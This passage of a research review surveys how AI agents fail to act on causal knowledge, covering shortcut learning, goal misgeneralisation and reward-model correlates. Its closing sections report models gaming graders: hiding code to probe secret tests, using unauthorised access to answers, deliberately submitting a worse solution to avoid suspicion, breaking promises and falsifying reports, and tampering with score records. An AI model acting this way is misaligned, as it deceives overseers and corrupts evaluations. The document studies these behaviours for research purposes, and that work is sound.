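An agent that makes a bad move may have misread the situation, wanted the wrong thing, or failed to act on what it represented. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these failures. Their agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid, shown to it in full as text. They trained probes to read the agent's position and the state of the key and door from its activations. They also inferred from its choices how much it valued each state.

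The belief-action gap is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action, given these beliefs and values. Suppose the probe assigns 80% probability to one square and 20% to another. Moving up is worth 3 from the first square and 0 from the second, while moving right is worth 1 from either. Moving up is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 on average, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 2.4 − 1 = 1.4.

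Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned. On states left out of their training, the probes found the agent's exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards, so the improvement did not seem to come from a sharper estimate of where the agent was.

But the size of the gap depends on the inferred values, which predicted the model's moves poorly. They correctly predicted 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent gap may be error in estimating what the model valued.

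Asking the model directly avoids this problem. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and still moved that way. They also interrupted its reasoning at many points to ask about the grid and its preferred move. The preferred move changed 682 times, and in only 14 of those cases did any of six reports about the current state change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Most of the changes therefore did not come from correcting a mistake about the grid that these questions covered.

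The researchers then edited the reasoning text by adding a sentence saying the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time. Editing the model's activations was much less effective. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random direction did. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning succeeded 21% of the time.

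The written reasoning strongly influenced the move. But the added sentence named a move, so the experiment shows that the model follows a stated conclusion, not that it uses the facts behind one. The activation edits also targeted the choice of move rather than the agent's representation of the walls or door, so they do not show that its representation of the grid has no effect on its moves.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in medicine. A probe trained on Qwen 2.5 7B ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, while the model's own answers detected 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. A model can rank cases almost perfectly and still miss most hazards if its threshold for raising an alarm is too high.

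### Causal caution that disappears in advice

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* comes closer to testing whether models apply causal knowledge. Each of its six scenarios describes a correlation that does not establish an effect. In one, firms that adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs, which differences in size and industry could explain. Four models received each scenario in two forms. One asked them to examine the data from a causal perspective, and the other asked for advice on a management decision. In a separate run, the request for advice was followed by one more sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table gives the share of answers that named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation:

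| Model | Causal analysis | Advice | After the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The extra sentence did not mention any particular problem, so the models had to find the problems themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons for a gap between knowing and doing: the model lacks the ability, has it but does not use it spontaneously, or has the right representations but does not connect them to its choice of action. These results fit the second reason, since the models seem to have the ability but rarely use it unprompted.

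The wording of the request strongly affected how cautious the advice was. Nearly all the cautious advice came from the one scenario where the request was about how to judge the evidence. In the other five, the request was for a recommendation or for help in justifying one, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious.

Only one of the two prompts explicitly asked for causal scrutiny, so the difference in percentages is less surprising than it looks. The scores also measure what the models wrote about the evidence, not whether their recommendations were wrong or changed on reconsideration. A model helping a manager defend a decision may leave out a confounder without treating the correlation as causal. All the prompts were in Japanese and concerned companies using AI, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers, including its own.

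### Curing an organism without a diagnosis

In the drone game, agents' designs were often much better than their explanations. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of gap in synthetic organisms. Each organism has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals and three measurable traits. One hidden fault pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. The fault is either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is always on. The names are invented, so the agent can't rely on knowledge of biology.

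The agent can run up to 31 experiments, enough to test every gene once with a few left over. It can block, boost or dampen genes, switch on signals, and observe the traits. It must then name the faulty part and the type of fault before trying to restore the organism to health. This order stops it from finding a cure by trial and error and then choosing a diagnosis to match.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus scored only 55% on diagnosis and Sonnet 35%. A diagnosis that named the right part but the wrong type of fault earned half marks. All seven models did better at restoring organisms than at diagnosing them, although the difference was small for the weakest.

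Suppose, for example, that gene A activates gene B, B slows growth, and a gene can be blocked even when it is stuck. If A is stuck high, growth is too slow, and blocking B restores it. An agent might conclude that B is stuck high, because that fault would also slow growth and blocking B would also restore it. To tell the two faults apart, the agent could block A, which restores growth only if A is the faulty gene.

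Running too few experiments does not explain the wrong diagnoses. When Gogleva and colleagues compared sessions by the same model, the diagnosis was correct in 26% of those with more experiments than usual and 29% of those with fewer. The right answer was also usually possible to find, because in 53 of the 60 organisms across all difficulty levels, the available experiments could distinguish the true fault from every other fault that fitted the initial symptoms.

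In 43 organisms, the initial symptoms fitted at least one wrong fault that an experiment could rule out. The agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, yet only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct. Such experiments made up 24% of the agents' choices, only slightly more than the 19% expected by chance.

The 91% somewhat overstates what the agents had to work with. A session counts even if its evidence rules out only one of several wrong faults. The researchers also identified the useful experiments by simulating each fault in the true network, which the agents could not see. Blocking A is decisive only if the agent knows, or has worked out, that A activates B.

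### Where the diagnosis goes wrong

Successful agents had usually tested the faulty part in both directions, for example by blocking and boosting the same gene. Diagnosis accuracy was 71% in sessions where agents tested the part in both directions, 4% where they tested it in only one, and zero where they never tested it.

This may be partly because agents that already suspect the right gene test it more thoroughly. In support of this explanation, a simple program that blocked and boosted every gene and knew the general form of the equations scored only 10% on diagnosis. Testing in both directions is therefore not enough without a good way to interpret the results.

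To find out which step fails, the researchers first gave the models a lot of help, then gradually withdrew it. When a model was shown one decisive result, two possible faults and the value predicted for each, it nearly always picked the right fault. But when the two predicted values were too close to tell apart, the models correctly answered "undetermined" only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually chose the fault whose predicted value was slightly closer to the result.

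The researchers then gave all the models the same records of complete investigations, nearly all of them by Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how often each model found the true fault in the 43 organisms:

| Model | Own investigation | Record only | Record and two possible faults | Record, faults and their predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 58% | 65% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 47% | 58% | 100% |
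| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 49% | 70% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 37% | 74% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12% | 42% | 56% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16% | 51% | 51% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26% | 77% | 53% | 88% |

The models could find the decisive experiment among about 22 others when given the predictions. Without the predictions, several did little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two faults. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to work out what each possible fault would cause. This is a failure of causal reasoning in a strict sense, because the task requires predicting the result of an intervention under two different causal models.

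Two details complicate this conclusion. Qwen 3.5 did much better when it had to name the fault itself than when it had to choose between two, so it may have found the fault without comparing predictions. The models also had to answer within 1,024 tokens, which left little room to work through 22 experiments under two hypotheses. A higher limit might have raised the scores.

The records also helped the weaker models. GPT-4o's score rose from 9% to 37% when it was given the records of another model's experiments, so some of its failures must have come from choosing poor experiments.

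### Habit, reasoning or reward

Greedy habits fit the bandit results best. Gemma2 2B mostly repeated whichever action appeared most often in its recent history, even when that action paid badly. Schmied and colleagues first attributed this to training on text, then added limited ability as a possible cause in the later version of their paper. The larger 27B model largely avoided this copying but remained greedy. Greediness can't explain the wrong diagnoses by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, because both models tested every gene in every session.

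Limited reasoning is a better explanation for those, because the models improved so much when given the predictions. It doesn't explain the missing caution in business advice well, since one general sentence was usually enough to restore that caution.

The third possibility is that training rewarded results and never required a diagnosis. In the example with genes A and B, an agent that blames the wrong gene still cures the organism. An agent rewarded only for cures would have no reason to learn which gene is responsible, and its cure rate would be a poor measure of its understanding. Richens and Everitt's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to agents that do well under many different interventions, and curing each organism once is a much weaker requirement.

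The instructions asked for a diagnosis and said that it would be scored, so rewards in the test were not the problem. Rewards in earlier training could still have affected the models' abilities. DeepMind's Alchemy agent is a precedent, because it learned to use the game's hidden rules only when it had an extra training task as well as the reward for points. Gogleva and colleagues did not train any models, so they could not test whether rewarding correct diagnoses would close the gap.

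## When trained networks follow a correlate instead of the cause

A network, like an agent rewarded only for cures, can score well in training by relying on a feature that accompanies the right answer but doesn't cause it. The mistake shows only on inputs where that feature no longer accompanies the right answer.

### Why training does not favour the cause

Suppose we train a network to recognise cows. Its reading of the animal's shape gives the right label for 95% of the training pictures. The background does equally well, because 95% of the cows are on grass and 95% of the other animals are not. The two features make their errors independently. We then use the network on new pictures, in which the background agrees with the label only half the time:

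| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 95% | 95% |
| Background only | 95% | 50% |
| Both, with a coin toss when they disagree | 95% | 72.5% |

All three rules are equally accurate in training, but the usual training loss also depends on confidence. The loss is about 0.20 with either feature alone and 0.08 with both, because the label is almost certain when the two agree. Training therefore pushes the network to use the background even after it has learned the shape. If both features were always right, either one alone could bring the loss to zero, and the network would probably rely on whichever was easier to learn.

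A network's design partly determines which features are easy for it to learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a simple three-layer network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with this layout but no better than chance when the shapes moved. It had learned to use location, although shape or the number of white pixels would also have worked in training. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

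The same review describes a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's rate of the disease.

Average accuracy can hide a network's reliance on a correlate. In Waterbirds, a standard image dataset, the type of bird correlates with the background. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that ordinary training gives 98.1% accuracy on average but 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background. A method that uses information about these combinations to focus training on the worst one raises its accuracy to 91.4% but lowers the average to 93.5%.

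But someone must first identify and label the correlate, and the gain may not hold when the data change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that worst-group accuracy under one remedy fell by about 35% when the mix of species within the rare group changed.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by imitating an expert. It uses pictures of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes.

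Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames at a time and the dashboard light comes on one frame late. The rule "brake if the light is on" then reproduces 95% of the braking frames. It misses only the first, when the driver reacts to a pedestrian. On the road, a network that follows this rule never starts to brake, because only its own braking would turn on the light. A network without the dashboard in its input has to respond to the pedestrian instead, and drives better. Unlike self-delusion, this failure does not require the expert to have hidden information.

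De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings better than one that did not. But when the two networks drove, the one with past positions covered about half the distance of the other and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4).

They reproduced the effect by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs of five simpler tasks. In the video game Pong, the previous action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. The network given this number again predicted the expert's moves better than the network without it, but played worse.

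They addressed this by intervening to find out which inputs affected the expert's action. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible answers. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, then compared subsets either by letting the network act and recording its total reward, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the network's actions differed most between subsets.

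In two control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, letting the network act identified the right inputs within tens of episodes. Asking the expert also helped, and it took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the learner gets into. In Hopper, DAgger needed tens of thousands of questions to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, only letting the network act worked.

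The method also needs inputs that correspond to separate factors. When the researchers rotated MountainCar's inputs so that each one mixed several factors, the reward fell from -137 to -145 when the method relied on acting, and from -140 to -165 when it relied on questions to an expert. Switching off a mixed input removes part of the cause along with the correlate, so this is again the problem of finding the right variables.

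Later methods avoid some of these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) works from recordings alone, but it assumes that the misleading correlate is the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies a task's starting state and needs neither expert answers nor rewards, though its tests covered only two simple control tasks.

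### Running past the coin

An agent that learns from reward can make the same kind of mistake about its goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level. After 200 million steps of training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

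Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. To find out what this agent was pursuing, they made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. However, the part of the network that predicts future reward gave the highest values near the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference.

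In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it mostly followed colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour for 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes. Agents trained on a second goal still partly valued features of the first. The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were consistent enough that a simple ranking predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of new pairs. The feature such agents follow outside training can depend on details of the set-up and on their training history.

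The wrong goal can even be a real cause of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where keys open chests and only opening chests earns points. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Collecting keys had always helped in training because there were never enough of them.

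### How much variation is enough

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere. These figures do not carry over to other tasks. When Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent with cheese near the top right corner, it kept using location as a guide until the area containing the cheese was quite large.

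*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a little variation in the training levels may not be enough. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a share α of the levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. An agent that earns nothing on those levels but does perfectly on the others loses at most α on average. If α is 1%, training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal.

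In their experiments, ordinary training needed about 10% of training levels to be of this kind in two games and 1% in a third. They also tested methods that train more often on levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible reward, a gap called regret. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, all these methods succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing ones. The most flexible method succeeded in all three games with as little as 0.001%, but only when a separate program calculated the best possible reward for each level.

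Without that program, the method estimated the best possible reward from the highest one the agent had ever earned on the level. This worked badly in a game with keys and chests, where the agent rarely did well by chance on the levels that distinguished the two goals, so the estimate was often too low to reveal its failures. All these methods also assume that the designers can produce such levels and reward the right behaviour in them. By contrast, *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by training further on levels with moved coins, without any reward information from them.

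### Robots with more data

A robot may learn to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stood next to it in training, as in an example from *CIVIL* (2025). Such links can persist even in very large datasets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on a collection of more than a million robot episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection. The collection combines many smaller datasets, each with its own scenes and tasks, so a policy can often infer the task from the scene and ignore the instruction.

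The researchers then trained a robot model called π0 on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When the viewpoints were swapped, the model succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding a third task filmed from both viewpoints raised this to 75%. In a simulation with another model, increasing the viewpoints from 2 to 10 while giving each task its own reduced success to zero, because each new viewpoint was another clue to the task.

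Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, compared several robot models on a similar task. They also tried a remedy that needs no new recordings. During training, a second network tries to identify the task from the visual features, and the robot model's visual part learns to make this difficult. The written instruction then becomes the more reliable guide. The table shows results with the viewpoints swapped:

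| Model | Did the wrong task, before | After the remedy | Succeeded, before | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% | 10% | 73% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 28% | 0% | 28% |

SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5 but never followed the viewpoint to the wrong task. Replacing its vision-language model with one that scored better on general benchmarks made it more prone to the shortcut. So neither size nor general ability predicted which models would follow the correlate. But the models differ in design and earlier training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Even with the remedy, π0.5 still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time after one of its three training runs.

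### Language models that follow hints

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found a similar effect in a language model with half a billion weights. They trained it by reinforcement learning on arithmetic questions with four possible answers, and each question came with an answer suggested by another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, the suggestions had almost no effect.

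Guessing among four answers is right 25% of the time, so a suggestion that is right half the time doubles the reward of a model that cannot do the sum. Soubki and colleagues describe the change at each training step with an equation from evolutionary biology:

change in the share of answers that follow the hint = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is 1 if an answer follows the hint and 0 if not, and ω is the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. For example, if 25% of answers follow the hint and the step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely, the covariance is 0.25 × 1.2 - 0.25 = 0.05, and the share rises to 30%. The equation accounts for a change once it has happened but does not predict the course of training.

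Larger language models also pick up correlates from text. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, and that people can exploit this to get around refusals. The paper did not test reasoning models, and its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative because the researchers could not confirm what those models were trained on. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in training text cause confident errors that persist in larger models. These findings and the robot results suggest that scale alone does not remove the problem, though there is little direct evidence about the strongest current models. More data clearly helps when it includes cases where the correlate and the cause do not occur together.

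### Missing knowledge or no reason to use it

A network that follows a correlate may never have learned the cause, or it may represent the cause but training never favored acting on it over the correlate. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that the second case is possible. If two goals require the same actions in every training environment, training can produce an agent that has a correct model of the world and pursues the wrong goal. In a new environment where the goals conflict, its accurate model helps it pursue the wrong one.

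After Gerigk and colleagues applied their remedy in the robot experiments, a probe could still identify from the visual features which task each viewpoint had been paired with in training, but most of the models no longer acted on that information. This is evidence about the correlate, the viewpoint, and does not show whether the models had understood the instructions before the remedy.

It is not known whether the CoinRun agent recognised coins and ignored them, or never learned to tell them from the scenery because nothing in its training depended on the difference. Training with moved coins would correct either fault, so the success of that training does not show which one the agent had. To find out, researchers could look for a representation of the coin's position in the original agent's activations, then edit it, as was done with the board in Othello-GPT, to see whether the agent's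 behaviour changes.

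## What the evidence implies for proxies that AI systems optimise

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. Designers can rarely specify what they want that exactly, so they usually train a system on a proxy, such as a score that people or another network give to its answers. The system may then increase something that only correlates with the goal. It may also learn how the score is produced and influence that process instead of pursuing the goal.

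### Causal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one that occurs when optimising a proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal. This can happen even when people only select among existing cases, because very high scores are partly luck or because the relationship is different in extreme cases. Causal Goodhart occurs only when somebody intervenes to raise the proxy and the intervention itself destroys the relationship.

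Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms. In metric manipulation, somebody sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes students' marks or somebody sets X in the first section's example. In the second form, somebody sets an intermediate step through which the goal affects the proxy. In the third, somebody sets a common cause of the proxy and the goal.

Setting a common cause of the proxy X and the goal Y can help achieve the goal. If we set the common cause Z to 1, Y is 1 in 90% of cases instead of 50%. But Y is then equally likely to be 1 whether X is 1 or 0, so X no longer helps us choose among cases.

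### Three agents and a record

Now let Y be the goal and add a record M, which copies Y exactly unless somebody overwrites it. As before, Z is a fair coin, and X and Y each copy Z with probability 0.9. An agent can take one of these actions:

| Action | Chance that Y = 1 | Chance that M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Set X to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Set Z to 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Overwrite M with 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent that aims for Y = 1 and chooses actions by correlation sets X to 1, because 82% of past cases with X = 1 also had Y = 1. Y then equals 1 only half the time. If the agent could change M, it might do that instead, because M correlates even more strongly with Y, but it would do no better.

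An agent that optimises for Y and has the causal graph sets Z, and Y is 1 90% of the time. An agent with the same graph that optimises for M instead raises M by overwriting the record, and Y is 1 only half the time, the same rate as for the agent without causal knowledge. Causal knowledge therefore helps achieve the intended goal only if the agent optimises for that goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The agent finds something that affects the metric but had never varied in the data used to choose that metric.

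It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour what it is pursuing. Suppose overseers catch an overwritten record with probability d and give no reward when they do. Overwriting then yields an average reward of 1 - d and setting Z yields 0.9, so an agent that pursues a high M will set Z whenever d is above 0.1. It will behave exactly like an agent that pursues Y until less frequent checks bring d below 0.1.

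### Correlates in reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. If r is the score, the usual formula for the chance that people prefer B to A is

exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

For example, if B scores 2 points more than A, the chance that B is chosen is 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices, so any feature that predicts the choices can raise the score, whether or not it caused them.

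Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested what happens when a robot optimises such a score. They worked with three simulated tasks whose true reward they knew. They used it to generate about 52,000 preferences between pairs of recordings, trained a reward model on these, and then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one:

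| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The failing robots scored higher on the learned rewards than the successful ones did (45.0 versus 3.4 in the reaching task), so poor training of the robots does not explain the failures.

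The failing robot in that task folded its arm and spun very fast. Its joint speed correlated with the preferences but was not part of the true reward. When the researchers removed all such features from the reward model's input, performance improved drastically. The reward model's accuracy on new pairs improved only slightly, so accuracy was a poor way to detect the problem.

The feeding robot made a different mistake. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the reward model learned to give higher rewards for moving it further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head. The spoon's position matters for feeding, but the learned formula was right only in front of the face. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as extremal Goodhart, so not all the harm measured in the table comes from mere correlates.

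The standard example for language models is length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to score length, and a language model trained on its scores will write longer answers that are no better. Here length is X, quality is Y and informativeness is Z. The paper expects the resulting curves to resemble those from ordinary noise in the reward model, so a growing gap between score and quality does not show whether the cause is noise or a reward model that scores length.

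### Reward models trained to ignore correlates

Several groups have tried to remove these correlates with causal methods. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) requires the score to stay the same if only a given correlate had been different:

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′,

where T(z) is the question and answer as they would have been if, for example, the length had been z.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) changes the training data instead. Some pairs of answers differ mainly in one feature that ought to matter. Other pairs are matched with an unrelated question and labelled a tie, because neither answer helps with that question. A reward model that has learned to score bullet points highly whatever the content will get these ties wrong, and training corrects it.

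*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates a reward model's internal representation into a causal and a non-causal part. On mathematics questions, the reward model's average score hardly varied with answer length (standard deviation 0.03) and was much less sensitive to it than the scores of strong alternatives. The paper also tests for sycophancy, where a model agrees with the user instead of giving a reliable answer.

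The length result is encouraging but narrow. It comes from comparing different answers that happened to be long or short, rather than from lengthening the same answer. The answers were also preferred ones from the usual test sets, whereas training pushes a language model towards unusual answers that score well. Tien and colleagues' reward models were also accurate on ordinary recordings, but optimising them still produced poor behaviour.

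Deciding what counts as a mere correlate is also difficult. For example, shortening a proof can remove a necessary step, yet a score that does not depend on length, in the sense of the formula above, must be the same with and without that step. The method also requires someone to identify length as the problem, and the tie labels help only with features that appear in the pairs.

Even a reward model that measured quality perfectly would correct only the first agent's mistake. It would not stop a capable agent from tampering with the files, tests or records used to calculate the score.

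### Siding with the grader

Some models already try to game the tests used to measure their performance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by the independent evaluator METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's secret tests. It also cites a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

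A model that cheats in this way may be pursuing a high score in general, or it may have learned only a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader (the process that scores its work) at all. Højmark and colleagues therefore define a model as reward-seeking to the extent that intervening on its beliefs about what the grader rewards changes its behaviour.

They change these beliefs by training the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The documents describe what the grader and another party prefer, but not how AI models behave, so the model cannot copy behaviour from them. Putting the preferences in the prompt would be easier, but models may recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and wrote the code that users were said to want.

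The two parties must want opposite things. A model that learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please the users. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model. One learns that the grader wants double quotation marks and users want single ones, and the other learns the reverse. If p and q are the shares of answers with double marks from the first and second copy, the measure is

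ln(p / (1 - p)) - ln(q / (1 - q)).

A positive value means the model favours the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, because the original model already favoured the grader.

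They then applied the method to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model favoured the grader more at later stages when the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or invented EU laws. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

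A further experiment replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap on the scale above |
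|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model became honest when the documents said that honesty earned reward. The documents did not cause its dishonesty, because it had broken its promise about as often before it saw any. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later models had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, but neither explained the trend.

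This is strong evidence about that run. Editing the model's belief about the grader changed what it did, so its knowledge guided its actions, unlike in the bandit and business advice cases discussed earlier. The evidence that reinforcement learning generally has this effect is weaker. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, forum user vigji (2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

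Training a model to cheat on tests seems to increase reward-seeking, though by very different amounts in different models. On one coding choice, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a trait even if no grader rewards it. Soubki and colleagues show this in a simulation that uses a simple table of action probabilities. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but traits that correlated positively with quality became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not spread. Reward-seeking would likewise have to appear occasionally before training could strengthen it.

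Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The forum post *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training has 1,000 steps, and a habit becomes 1% more common relative to other habits at each step where it works. One habit is a trick that works in a single environment and starts out 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the reward. If training uses only that environment, both habits grow equally and the trick stays 1,000 times as common. If training is split equally among ten environments, the trick works in only 100 steps and grows by a factor of 2.7. Reasoning about the reward works in all 1,000 steps and grows by a factor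 of about 21,000, so it ends up nearly eight times as common as the trick.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate. In the model, enough variety can always make up for that initial rarity.

Trying to do what users want is also a general strategy, so it beats a narrow trick when training is varied. Reward-seeking has an advantage over it only where the grader makes mistakes. If the grader rewards reward-seeking but not honest work in 50 of the 1,000 steps, reward-seeking becomes 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.6, times as common relative to honest work. The grader's accuracy therefore matters as well as the variety of tasks.

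This limits how much varying the tasks can help, although it worked for agents that follow a correlate. Moving the coin around helps because running to the right then stops earning reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will keep earning reward however varied the tasks are. Varied tasks can expose such a model only if they include cases where the grader rewards the behaviour people want but the model predicts that it will reward something else.

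### What better causal models would change

We have good reason to expect systems with better causal models to avoid optimising correlates that don't affect the outcome. The best agents in the drone game often escaped the antenna trap by testing designs, and small networks judged the direction of an effect better from experiments than from confounded observations. In both cases, the score was close to what the researchers cared about, and the systems had little room to tamper with it.

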